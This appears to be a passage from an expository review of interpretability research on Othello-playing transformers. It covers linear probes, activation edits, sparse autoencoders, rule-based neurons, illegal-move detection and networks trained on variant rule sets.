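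But editing also became much less effective in the variant with easier placement and flips, where the legal moves still depend on the whole board. That result is harder to dismiss, so edits may succeed in ordinary Othello partly because of that game's particular rules.

An edit may fail because the probe found the wrong way to change the activations, even if the network has a usable representation. Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks on Rayworld, a simple world in which two discs move at constant speed and the network receives only a single row of pixels. Probes could read the positions of the discs, but edits along the probes' directions failed to move them. The researchers then tried what they call an inverse map, which predicts the activations from the state, and used its output to overwrite one layer. The network then predicted the view from the new positions.

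### When any algorithm fits any network

Even successful edits, which look like the strongest evidence that a network carries out a particular algorithm, can mislead if researchers are free to use any mapping between the two, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show how serious this problem is in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

Causal abstraction is a framework that treats an algorithm as a correct description of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding changes to the network's activations. In Othello, we could take the contents of square D4 from one game, insert them into another, and use the algorithm to compute the new legal moves. We then make the same swap in the network, using a reversible mapping to find the part of the activations that represents D4. The interchange intervention accuracy is the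 share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can produce every output. A complicated enough mapping can then recognise each input from its activations and supply whatever activations lead to the required answer, so the algorithm's variables exist in the mapping rather than in the network.

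The experiments suggest that the problem is also practical. In one, the task was to name the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. Using a nonlinear mapping, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, the match to an untrained network was more than 80%.

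Restricting the mapping to linear functions removes most of this freedom, but a linear mapping can miss information that a network represents nonlinearly. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. There is no agreed rule for how complicated a mapping may be. In the language model that the researchers followed through training, the linear mapping's scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible mapping worked almost perfectly from the start. The researchers see this as a reason to favour linear mappings but say they can't justify that preference formally. Even the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

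A better safeguard may be to test the mapping on cases unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a nonlinear mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it did poorly because it had learned something about particular names instead of the general algorithm.

This objection applies less strongly to the Othello edits. Sutter and colleagues trained their mappings to make the network give the right output after a swap, whereas Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board, then used them to make edits. Their training didn't reward the probes for producing the right moves, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if adding the "mine" direction repeatedly changed the network's legal moves correctly without affecting a board that the network uses. The edits also worked on unreachable positions, which makes coincidence even less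 likely. The edit strength in Lee and colleagues' test was adjustable, which weakens this argument a little, but adjusting a single number leaves far less room for overfitting than training a flexible nonlinear mapping.

For ordinary Othello, there is strong evidence that the board can be read from the activations and that it affects the model's moves, though this doesn't settle whether the model knows the game. The method still depends on a person to choose the labels. Researchers can train probes for other properties, and Cao and colleagues use them to study rule violations as well as the board. But with Othello-GPT, it took a second group of researchers to think of the labels "mine" and "yours", even though the state of every square was known and there were only three possible states.

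## Can readable parts be found without knowing in advance what to look for?

A probe can only detect what someone thought to label. If Othello-GPT also tracked how many moves the opponent has left, researchers would find out only if they guessed this and trained a probe for it. The rules of Othello at least suggest what to look for.

Sparse autoencoders split activations into parts without using labels, and researchers then try to work out what each part means.

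### A dictionary for activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list, the dictionary. For Othello-GPT, x has 512 numbers and the dictionary might have 8,192 items. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard version as

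f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. It computes one number for each dictionary item and replaces negative numbers with zero, so an item is either off or on with some strength. The second line is the decoder. The columns of W_d are the dictionary items, each a vector of length 1, and the decoder adds them up in the strengths given by f. (bₑ and b_d are learned constants.) Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the average of

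‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of all the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of items for every vector. A larger λ gives fewer active items and a less accurate reconstruction.

Suppose x is (1.2, 2.2, 1.1, 0.4) and the dictionary has twenty items, including (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). With strengths of 2, 1 and 0.5, these three add up to exactly x, and the other seventeen are off. The reconstruction error is zero and the penalty is 3.5λ. If the first item turned out to be on exactly when D4 is mine, we could read that fact from its strength alone, although the item affects two of the four entries of x.

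Researchers developed the method to untangle features in superposition. An Othello position is a poor fit for it, because the position isn't sparse.

### Searching for the squares

Cao and colleagues cite an early attempt on Othello, reported in 2024, in which a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 1,024 items found only 9 of the 180 board-state features that linear probes could find in the same network. All nine distinguished empty squares from occupied ones, which can be read directly from the move list. Training on an earlier layer, with separate weights for the encoder and decoder, later raised the count to 33. The network was also weak, with an error rate of about 5%.

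Karvonen and colleagues did a much larger test later that year. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on Li and colleagues' original Othello-GPT and as many on a chess network of the same design, which had learned from 16 million human games. They scored the results in two ways, both based on precision and recall. An item's precision for "D4 is mine" is the share of the times it is on when D4 really is mine. Its recall is the share of the positions where D4 is mine in which it is on. F1 combines the two:

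F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If D4 were mine in a quarter of positions, an item that was always on would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of only 0.4.

The coverage score takes the best single item for each fact about the board and averages the F1 scores of these items. Board reconstruction uses items in combination. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every fact that each item indicated with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games, they predicted a fact whenever any of its items was on, then compared the resulting board with the real one, ignoring empty squares. The table gives the best scores.

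| Score | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

For Othello, the items together give nearly the whole board, but usually no single item represents "D4 is mine". An item might be on only when D4, E4 and F4 are all mine. It would have perfect precision for D4 but poor recall, so it would help with reconstruction but add little to coverage.

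The penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose "D4 is mine" and "E4 is mine" are directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. When both facts are true, using a separate item for each gives a penalty of 2λ. A single item pointing halfway between them can reproduce their sum with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. If the two facts often occur together and the dictionary has room, training will tend to add the combined item, even if the network stores the facts separately. The parts the autoencoder finds may therefore not be the ones the network uses.

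Changes to the training method haven't removed this tendency. The ordinary penalty also makes strengths smaller than they should be, since it falls by the same amount whether a strong item or a weak one is reduced. Karvonen and colleagues' remedy, p-annealing, replaces each strength f in the penalty with fᵖ and gradually lowers p from 1 to 0.2. At p = 0.2, a strength of 4 adds only 1.32 times as much to the penalty as a strength of 1. This improved the scores, but in the example above, the combined item would add 1.07 to the penalty and separate items would add 2, so combining them would reduce the penalty even more than before.

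In 2026, Cao and colleagues used the same scoring program to compare eight types of autoencoder, each with around 220 active items per position. Reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, and coverage in their wider set of trials reached only about 0.5. They chose the eight for similar sparsity rather than for the highest score, and five came from Karvonen and colleagues' collection, so they were not trying to set a record. Still, their results show no sign of a large improvement since 2024.

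They argue that the coverage score for Othello can't exceed 0.667, because the program counts only the 128 facts about discs but divides by 192. If so, 0.52 is a considerably better result than it appears. But that limit would also make the linear probe's 0.99 impossible, unless Karvonen and colleagues scored the probes differently.

### Finding things nobody labelled

Autoencoders recover the Othello board less well than probes do, so the main reason to use them is that they might find something new. In the chess network, Karvonen and colleagues found an item for moves that answer a diagonal check by pinning a piece, and another for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. They also report that many items reflected only surface details of the text.

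In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on each of the eight layers of their own Othello network and searched for features that indicated stable discs, which cannot flip for the rest of the game. They found the most such features in layers 2 to 4. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it had a 95% chance of being stronger in a random position where the stability property holds than in a random position where it doesn't.

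That item's square was a corner, though, and a disc in a corner can never flip, so an item for "this corner is occupied" would get the same score without representing stability. The labels are also doubtful for other squares. Du and colleagues counted an edge disc as stable if it was next to a stable disc, apparently of either colour. But if Black holds A1, White holds B1 and C1 is empty, Black can play C1 and flip B1. Du and colleagues also found that results varied between training runs, and they suggest that the items may represent arrangements of edges and corners instead.

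The researchers conclude that autoencoders give clearer features than linear probes, but their comparison can't establish this. For the autoencoders, they mapped which squares the best features indicated. For the probes, they mapped how many of the network's neurons had weights pointing in roughly the same direction as each probe. These maps measure different things. They also didn't test whether changing any feature affected the predicted moves.

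Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to describe the items systematically. The network had six layers and played on a 6 × 6 board, and about 99.6% of its top predictions were legal. Zhang trained two kinds of dictionary for every layer, a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's items therefore describe a step in the computation instead of a state. Zhang then used a program to predict when each item was on from a short series of yes-or-no questions, chosen from a list of about 700. The table shows the share of items predicted almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.99.

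| Layer | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Many of the clearest items describe the move list. One, for example, is on until somebody plays a particular square. Some items describe the position itself, such as one in the fifth layer for an opposing disc on a certain square, but most items in the later layers have no short description. Zhang attributes this partly to the list of questions, because between 13% and 20% of items seemed to depend on something the list didn't include. So a person still has to think of the right concept before anyone can recognise it.

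Replacing parts of the network with these dictionaries barely changed its accuracy. Zhang takes this to mean that any unreadable items reflect the network's own representations rather than a badly trained dictionary. But the training rewarded dictionaries only for correct predictions and few active items, not for reproducing the original activations, so a dictionary could keep the predictions right while computing something slightly different from the part it replaced. Zhang also changed selected items in six tests and concludes that the network uses them, but all six tests come from one 32-move game.

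### An agent that has to work out the rule

In Othello the rules never change, so no activation needs to record which rules apply. In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent sorts coloured shapes into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule the agent is never given. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which each episode uses one of two rules.

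| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape goes into the same bucket under both rules, so an agent can try a bucket that fits one rule and switch to the other rule if the game rejects the move. An agent that guesses the rule correctly half the time would average half a mistake per nine-shape episode, or about 0.056 per shape.

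The agent was a six-layer transformer that received the board and up to eight earlier rounds. The researchers trained it first to imitate successful moves and then with rewards. They froze its weights before recording its activations, so any change of strategy within an episode had to come from the history in its input. In one episode under rule 1, the agent put a triangle in bucket 2, a move that fits rule 2. The move was rejected, and the agent then put a triangle in bucket 3 and continued according to rule 1.

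Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations and checked which items matched the agent's chosen shape or bucket. They kept the items with at least 80% precision for each concept. At least one of a shape's items was on in 78.5% of the decisions where the agent chose that shape. For buckets, the figure was 100%. But when any of a bucket's items was on, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51.3% of the time. Pooling precise items can lower precision this much because each may be wrongly on in different decisions, so their errors add up.

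These scores concern the agent's move, and the study has no score for how well the items match the rule in force. The closest evidence comes from two items. The first was on at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, which the game accepted about half the time. This item evidently reflects the agent's opening guess, since it is on whichever rule holds. The second was on when the agent put a square in bucket 2, which the game consistently accepted. That move is correct only under rule 1, so the item could represent the rule, but it could also represent just the move. An agent that has worked out the rule will put squares in bucket 2 only when rule 1 holds, so the item would be on in the same episodes either way.

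The training also favoured information about moves. Besides the usual two terms, the loss included the error in predicting the agent's action scores from the active items, so it is unsurprising that the items carry a lot of information about the chosen bucket.

Tan and colleagues made no interventions, although this game is well suited to interventions. Researchers could take an episode in which the game had just accepted a move under rule 2 and replace the active items with those recorded after a rejection. If the agent then switched to the buckets of rule 1, the items would contain its working belief about the rule. If it changed only one move and then returned to rule 2, they would contain only a plan for that move.

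### Readable items from random networks

Researchers can find readable items even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote a description for each of 100 items from each autoencoder. It then received passages with some words marked and judged from the description whether the marked words were the ones that activated the item.

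For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control where each word got a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores were close to chance.

The control suggests that descriptions can score well because some items respond to a single word, which makes them easy to describe. Even a network with random weights gives a word the same starting vector each time, and the random layers don't necessarily destroy that pattern, so an autoencoder can find an item for that word. Heap and colleagues found that items from random networks usually responded to one or a few words in every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider variety in later layers. They argue that a high average score for the descriptions doesn't prove that autoencoders find more in trained networks, but they don't rule it out.

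The same could easily happen with Othello. An untrained network still receives the moves, so an item for "the last move was C4" might be readable without reflecting anything the network learned. Zhang's items for unplayed squares may be partly of this kind.

Karvonen and colleagues' test answers this objection well for board games because it included an untrained network. Their autoencoders reconstructed the Othello board with a score of 0.95 from the trained network and 0.08 from the untrained one. Heap and colleagues suggest that the results for language and board games differ because of the data. They argue that rare words in language tend to carry a specific meaning, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare.

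The scoring probably matters too, because a description can score well for any consistent pattern, even a single word, while a reconstructed board has to match the real discs, and random weights don't compute flips. Model size may also matter, since random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low and Othello-GPT is smaller still. The criticism is therefore weaker when researchers compare items against a known position and include an untrained network as a baseline. Neither Du and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues included an untrained network.

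### Taking the weights apart

Even a perfect dictionary of activations would describe only what the network represents at each moment, but the rules are in the weights. Transcoders partly address this, because each item links something in an MLP's input to something in its output, but they replace the original weights with new ones.

Parameter decomposition works on the original weights directly. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

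W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points along one direction, v, and outputs a proportional amount along another, u. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a piece with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the first piece gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0), so we could remove the second without changing the answer. For the input (1, −1), only the second piece matters. Each piece has a clear role, although both calculations use all four original weights.

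There are endless ways to split a matrix, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced in 2025, searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, only a few of which the network needs for any given input. A small additional network estimates how much each piece matters for that input. Training then turns the unimportant pieces down by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. Intervening on the pieces is therefore part of the method, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained only to reproduce activations.

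A rule has the same pattern of use. The weights that make the network predict C4 as legal when a disc there would trap D4 are present in every game but matter only in some positions. A decomposition might separate these weights into a piece that researchers could read, remove and test. Removing that piece should then make the network miss C4 in exactly the positions where the rule matters, without changing its other predictions.

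Othello-GPT may not divide as neatly. The flipping rule could involve attention heads and neurons in several layers, in which case the method would produce many pieces that someone would still have to group and interpret. Neither these Othello studies nor the Game of Hidden Rules study decomposed weights this way, so they provide no evidence about whether the pieces would correspond to rules.

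## How can the rules themselves, and not only the position, be recovered?

The contents of D4 correspond to a direction in the activations, so a probe can find them with a single matrix. A rule relates facts to one another and has no direction of its own. The legality rule for C4 determines whether a move there is legal from the squares on every line leading away from it. To recover this rule from Othello-GPT, researchers have to find which activations the network combines, how it combines them and how the result changes the score of C4. They then have to repeat this for the other 59 squares, since the network may treat each one differently.

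A transformer has too few layers to replay a game move by move. If it finishes the board for move 19 in its fifth layer, the vector for move 20 can't use that board until the sixth. On a 6 × 6 board, updating the position one move at a time would take 31 layers, according to Wong's *othello gpt 1* (2025), yet the eight-layer network in that study seemed to need only five. The network must have worked on the boards for many moves in parallel, so researchers can't expect to extract a single routine for flipping discs.

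### From the moves to the board

The board in Othello-GPT's activations changes as the update rule requires. Cao and colleagues took 1,000 points in games where a move flipped exactly one disc, and compared that move with another legal move by the same player that left the disc alone. They measured the disc's ownership as the difference between a probe's scores for "mine" and "yours". This difference changed by an average of 13.98 between the two moves, which shifts the odds between the two owners by a factor of about a million.

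To learn how the network makes this change, researchers have to trace the probe's reading back to specific neurons and attention heads. Jennifer Lin and colleagues did this in 2024 and, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that many neurons follow explicit logical rules about a few squares. Two working notes from their project go through examples step by step.

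Empty squares are the easier part of the board to work out. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* reports that, for each of the 60 squares outside the centre, a first-layer neuron activates only when a player has just filled that square. One attention head in the same layer carries forward which square was filled one move ago, and another does the same for two moves ago. Other heads attend to all of one player's earlier moves and probably cover the rest of the game, though the note traces only the two most recent moves.

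In the 6 × 6 network, Wong found a third-layer head that mostly tracks whether one square, D5, is empty. If D5 is in the move list, the head attends to that move and adds "D5 is not empty" to the residual stream. Otherwise it attends to the start of the game and adds "D5 is empty". Wong could see this rule in the weights themselves by multiplying the head's weight matrices by probe directions. But a probe could already read which squares were empty after the first layer, and Wong couldn't explain why the network would compute this again for D5.

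Ownership is harder to track. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows one case, in which the probe couldn't identify the owner of C4 after the first layer but correctly read "yours" after the second. The second layer's MLP made most of the difference. One of its largest contributions came from neuron 421, which follows a local rule:

If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

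"Yours" can be right because the turn has passed to the other player. The real update rule also requires opposing discs on the trapped squares and one of the player's own at the end of the line, but the neuron depends only on whether squares are occupied. In 37 of the 50 games the note examines, B4 and C4 both belonged to the player who had just played A4, and the neuron activated. In six, B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron did not activate. In the other seven, at least one of the two discs belonged to the opponent, and the neuron activated wrongly. Its rule was right about B4 and C4 in 43 of the 50 games. In the seven where it was wrong, the probe usually gave the correct owner by the fourth or fifth layer.

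The note also explains how an empty B4 keeps neuron 421 off. A first-layer neuron activates if B4 isn't in the move list when a player plays A4, and its output suppresses neuron 421. Three attention heads supply the information about B4. Yet this mechanism accounts for only 20% to 25% of the change in the reading for C4, because neuron 421 contributed about 37% of the change and the move A4 was responsible for only about 60% of the neuron's activation. The note conjectures that the network assembles the board from very many such rules.

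Attention also helps keep the owner of each disc up to date. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Jim Maar, 2025) describes heads that copy each disc's owner from earlier moves, with the most weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. To test this description, Maar reduced the input of the attention layers to a few directions, mainly "mine", "yours" and "flipped". A probe read the same owner from the resulting output as from the normal output for 81.8% of discs over 64,000 games, and for up to 97% in some layers and parts of the board. Guessing between two owners would be right about half the time. Maar considers the description a rough approximation.

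Maar's attempt to isolate the flipping rule failed. One neuron in the second layer seemed to flip discs along the diagonal that ends at C2, so Maar defined local rules, each specified by the disc at the end of the line, the direction and the number of discs to flip. A program listed the neurons that were more active when each rule applied. For each move, it left the neurons for the relevant rules alone and set all the others to their average activation. The probe should still have shown the right flips if these neurons did the flipping, but it did no better than when every neuron was set to its average, except in later layers, where many neurons were left alone.

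Maar takes this as mild evidence that individual neurons don't carry out readable rules, but also mentions a possible bug in the code. The failure could still be compatible with local rules. If neurons often activate wrongly, as neuron 421 did, other neurons must correct them, and the test disabled those other neurons too.

### From the board to the legal moves

Once the activations contain the board, a neuron can detect whether a move would trap a line of the opponent's discs. In the sixth layer of the 6 × 6 network, Wong found a neuron that activates strongly when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's disc and F4 holds a disc of the player to move. The neuron then raises the score of F2, which is a legal move because a disc there would trap the opponent's disc between two of the player's own.

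A neuron can do this with one weighted sum. Suppose each of the three facts contributes 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the neuron adds a constant of −2. The total is 1 when all three are true and at most 0 otherwise. Negative totals are then set to zero, so the neuron is active only when all three facts are true, which makes it an "and". Other lines can also make F2 legal, and each line can have its own neuron. Adding these neurons' outputs works as an "or", because any of them can raise the score.

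According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Lin and colleagues found such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers of the standard Othello-GPT and confirmed with interventions that these neurons affect the predicted moves. Cao and colleagues report that, in the same work, the scores of legal moves rose gradually over the layers, so no single layer determines which moves are legal.

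All these neurons seem to rely on the same copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* trained a linear probe on the activations after the sixth layer, and it read 99.4% of squares correctly. After the probe's directions were removed from the activations, a new probe was right only 33% of the time, which is chance level for three states. If the network had kept a second copy in other directions, a linear probe should have found it.

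One of Maar's results complicates this account. Before the last MLP, Maar reduced the residual stream to its value after the first layer and the output of the last layer's attention. This removed everything the second to seventh layers had added directly, including any increases in the scores of legal moves. Even so, the network's top prediction was illegal in only 0.061% of cases, compared with 0.007% normally. The missing information must have reached the last MLP through the last layer's attention, so the middle layers' direct effect on the scores is not the only route to a legal move.

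### Writing neurons as formulas

Tracing one neuron can take pages of analysis, and Othello-GPT has 16,384 neurons. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates this analysis with decision trees. Each tree predicts how active one neuron is from at most four yes-or-no questions. Each question checks one of 320 facts about the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The researchers trained the trees on positions from 6,000 games.

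A program then turns each tree into a logical formula. Every path that leads to a high activation becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and the program joins the paths by "or". It also simplifies the conditions, so "E2 is not yours and E2 is not empty" becomes "E2 is mine". A neuron that raises the score of C1 might have this formula:

C1 is empty, and D2 is yours, and E3 is mine; or C1 is empty, and D1 is yours, and E1 is mine.

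In words, the neuron is active if a disc on C1 would trap D2 along the diagonal or D1 along the row. Researchers can also enter a pattern, such as the one on the diagonal, and get a list of the neurons whose formulas it satisfies.

The researchers counted a neuron as well described if its tree had an R² above 0.7, meaning that the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activation. In the sixth layer (layer 5 in the study, which counts from 0), 913 of the 2,048 neurons passed, or about 45%. Trees did better than a regression that adds up the effects of a few facts. We would expect this if the neurons test for combinations of facts, because a sum can predict some activation even when only part of a combination is present.

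To check the descriptions, the researchers replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of the trees that described them. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, performance dropped sharply, most in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore preserve much of what these neurons contribute. But the other neurons kept working normally, so the network was still far from being made entirely of readable rules.

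In a second, more specific test, the researchers chose two three-square patterns for each playable square, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. Either pattern makes the square a legal move. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions where only that pattern held with positions where only the other held, which served as the control. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area.

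| Effect on the legal move | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% | 0.76% |

Removing the neurons did much more harm where the target pattern held, so they are clearly connected to the patterns in their formulas. But the network rarely lost the move completely. In about two-thirds of the target positions, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the network must also detect the pattern. The contrast between target positions and controls was weaker for the 12 squares around the centre. With those squares included, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of target positions and 1.5% of controls.

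Some of the gap may come from the limit of four questions. A move that traps three discs has five conditions: an empty square, three opposing discs and one of the player's own. Of the 960 patterns in each player's legality rule, 428 trap three or more discs, so a single path through these trees can't fully check any of those 428. The researchers also point out that a tree fitted to one neuron misses anything that several neurons compute jointly.

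A good formula for when a neuron activates may still not show what the neuron does. Of the four neurons whose trees best matched "G2 was flipped", two recorded the new owner of G2, and the other two did something else related to that square.

### Detecting a broken rule

Cao and colleagues instead asked whether the activations show that a move has broken a rule. They sorted illegal moves by which of three conditions they broke: the square must be empty, the move must trap a disc, and it must be that player's turn. They substituted illegal moves of each kind at various points in 800 games. The move lists in each comparison differed only in the latest move.

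A linear probe on the activations after the sixth layer distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with 89% accuracy. A second probe, which chose among "legal" and the three kinds of violation, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Othello-GPT had trained only on legal games, so nothing in its training directly rewarded it for marking a past move as illegal.

The second probe did worst on moves onto occupied squares, although these violations are the easiest to find in the move list, where the same square appears twice. This may be because such a move adds "this square is not empty" to a board where that was already true, so the result could look much like an ordinary position.

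The first probe also had a reported AUROC of 0.94, so a random illegal move had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a random legal one. For example, if two illegal moves scored 3 and 1 and two legal moves scored 2 and 0, the illegal move would score higher in three of the four pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe needs labelled examples of illegal moves. To do without them, Cao and colleagues measured how far the activation vector z moves from one turn to the next:

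d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

They compared this distance with its usual value at the same point in legal games and treated shorter steps as suspicious. The final score is higher when the steps from the suspect move onward are unusually short compared with the four steps before it. This score had an AUROC of about 0.68 for illegal moves overall, 0.76 for moves that trapped nothing and 0.60 for moves on occupied squares.

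An illegal move might produce a short step because the network has no discs to flip and so changes its board less. That would fit the detector's good result on moves that trap nothing. But a move on an occupied square ought to change the board even less, and the detector was worst at finding those moves.

The researchers then measured the same distance between item strengths in each of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder. The best, a gated autoencoder, had an AUROC of about 0.75. They chose it using the same 500 games that gave this score, so the improvement probably looks slightly larger than it is.

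Neither version of the detector would work well as an alarm. At the threshold the researchers chose for the original activations, it caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. When Othello-GPT generated 1,000 games by itself, 885 contained only legal moves, which suggests roughly one illegal move in 500. At that rate, the detector would raise about 160 false alarms for every illegal move the model made.

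These results concern the outcome of the rules more than the rules themselves. A probe for "this move trapped nothing" doesn't reveal which squares the network checked. Cao and colleagues show that short steps accompany illegal moves, but they make no causal claim. They leave for later work whether pushing the activations in a certain direction would make the network break a particular rule.

### Changing the rules

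Chawla and colleagues trained each network on 40 million games, half from one version of Othello and half from another, to separate what the network stores about the rules from everything else it has learned. They used ordinary Othello and three variants.

| Variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | A move flips only the outermost two discs of a trapped line |
| DelFlank | The starting discs are spread out, a player may place a disc next to any of their own, and trapped discs disappear |
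| Iago | The rules stay the same, but the names of the squares are scrambled |

Every network learned both of its games almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.98 out of 1. The researchers fitted separate board probes for the two games in each network and compared their directions. The directions for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers. For ordinary Othello and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after one set of directions was rotated to best match the other. The edits described earlier, in which a probe from one game changed the board in another, worked even with a similarity of 0.67.

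For Iago, the rise from 0.03 to 0.98 mentioned earlier needs a baseline, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has many adjustable angles and only 192 directions to match. Random directions also started at about 0.03 and reached 0.68 after the best rotation. The evidence that the network represents the board the same way under both sets of names is therefore the difference between 0.68 and 0.98.

A further test makes overfitting an unlikely explanation. Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation for all layers and tested it on new games. They gave the network moves with the ordinary names, rotated the activations in one layer and checked whether the network predicted the corresponding moves under the scrambled names. Its predictions were nearly perfect when they rotated any one of the first seven layers. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, far worse than guessing. In the last layer, the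 rotation worked well only early in the game, presumably because no layers remained to process the rotated board.

### Choosing between two sets of rules

NoMidFlip creates a harder problem, because the same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. If a player traps three discs in a line, all three flip in ordinary Othello, but only two flip in NoMidFlip. The network doesn't receive the name of the game, so the best it can do is estimate how likely each game is and combine their legal moves:

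P(next move) = P(game 1) × P(next move in game 1) + P(game 2) × P(next move in game 2)

Since the players chose at random, the number of legal moves at each turn gives some evidence about which game they were playing. Suppose every move in a list is legal in both games, and the number of legal moves differs at only one turn, with 8 in ordinary Othello and 10 in NoMidFlip. The move recorded at that turn had a probability of 1/8 in ordinary Othello and 1/10 in NoMidFlip, so the odds are 10 to 8 for ordinary Othello, or about 56% to 44%. If ordinary Othello now has nine legal moves, a move legal only there should get a probability of 0.56/9, or about 6%.

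In the first four layers, probes for the probability of each game did no better than a probe given only the list of moves. From the fifth layer on, they were about 90% accurate. Chawla and colleagues then took the difference between the directions for NoMidFlip and ordinary Othello and added it to the activations. In the fifth layer, this significantly increased the probability of moves that were legal in NoMidFlip, but it had little effect in the other layers. The network's representation of the board hardly changed, even on the squares where the two games disagreed.

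To find the parts responsible, the researchers set each component's output to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network distinguished the games. The three components with the largest effects were the fourth-layer MLP, the fifth-layer MLP and one attention head in the fifth layer. Removing that head had about ten times the effect of removing the next most important head in its layer.

The fourth layer's MLP compares the boards that the two games would produce. Its output strongly favours the correct game's version of a square when the boards differ there, and is close to zero when they match. Across squares, the size of this output had a correlation of 0.975 with how often the boards differ. This is a rare case where researchers can link a known difference between two update rules to a specific network component.

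They also tested whether this circuit selects the rules. Using one set of ambiguous games, they found the direction in each component that separates ordinary Othello from NoMidFlip, then adjusted the components along these directions in other games. They measured the effect only on moves legal in exactly one of the two games. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello normally received 0.48 of the total probability on these moves. Pushing the circuit towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 0.68, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. Applying the same procedure to the second most important head left the share unchanged.

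Removing the circuit did little damage to ordinary predictions, lowering the total probability of legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. Someone who measured only overall accuracy could easily have missed what the circuit does.

The mechanism was different in the network trained on ordinary Othello and DelFlank. DelFlank allows so many more moves that its games soon become recognisable. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 to be legal in ordinary Othello up to the tenth move. When they gave the network longer move lists that were legal in both games, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network was evidently processing these games as ordinary Othello and had mostly stopped representing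 the DelFlank board.

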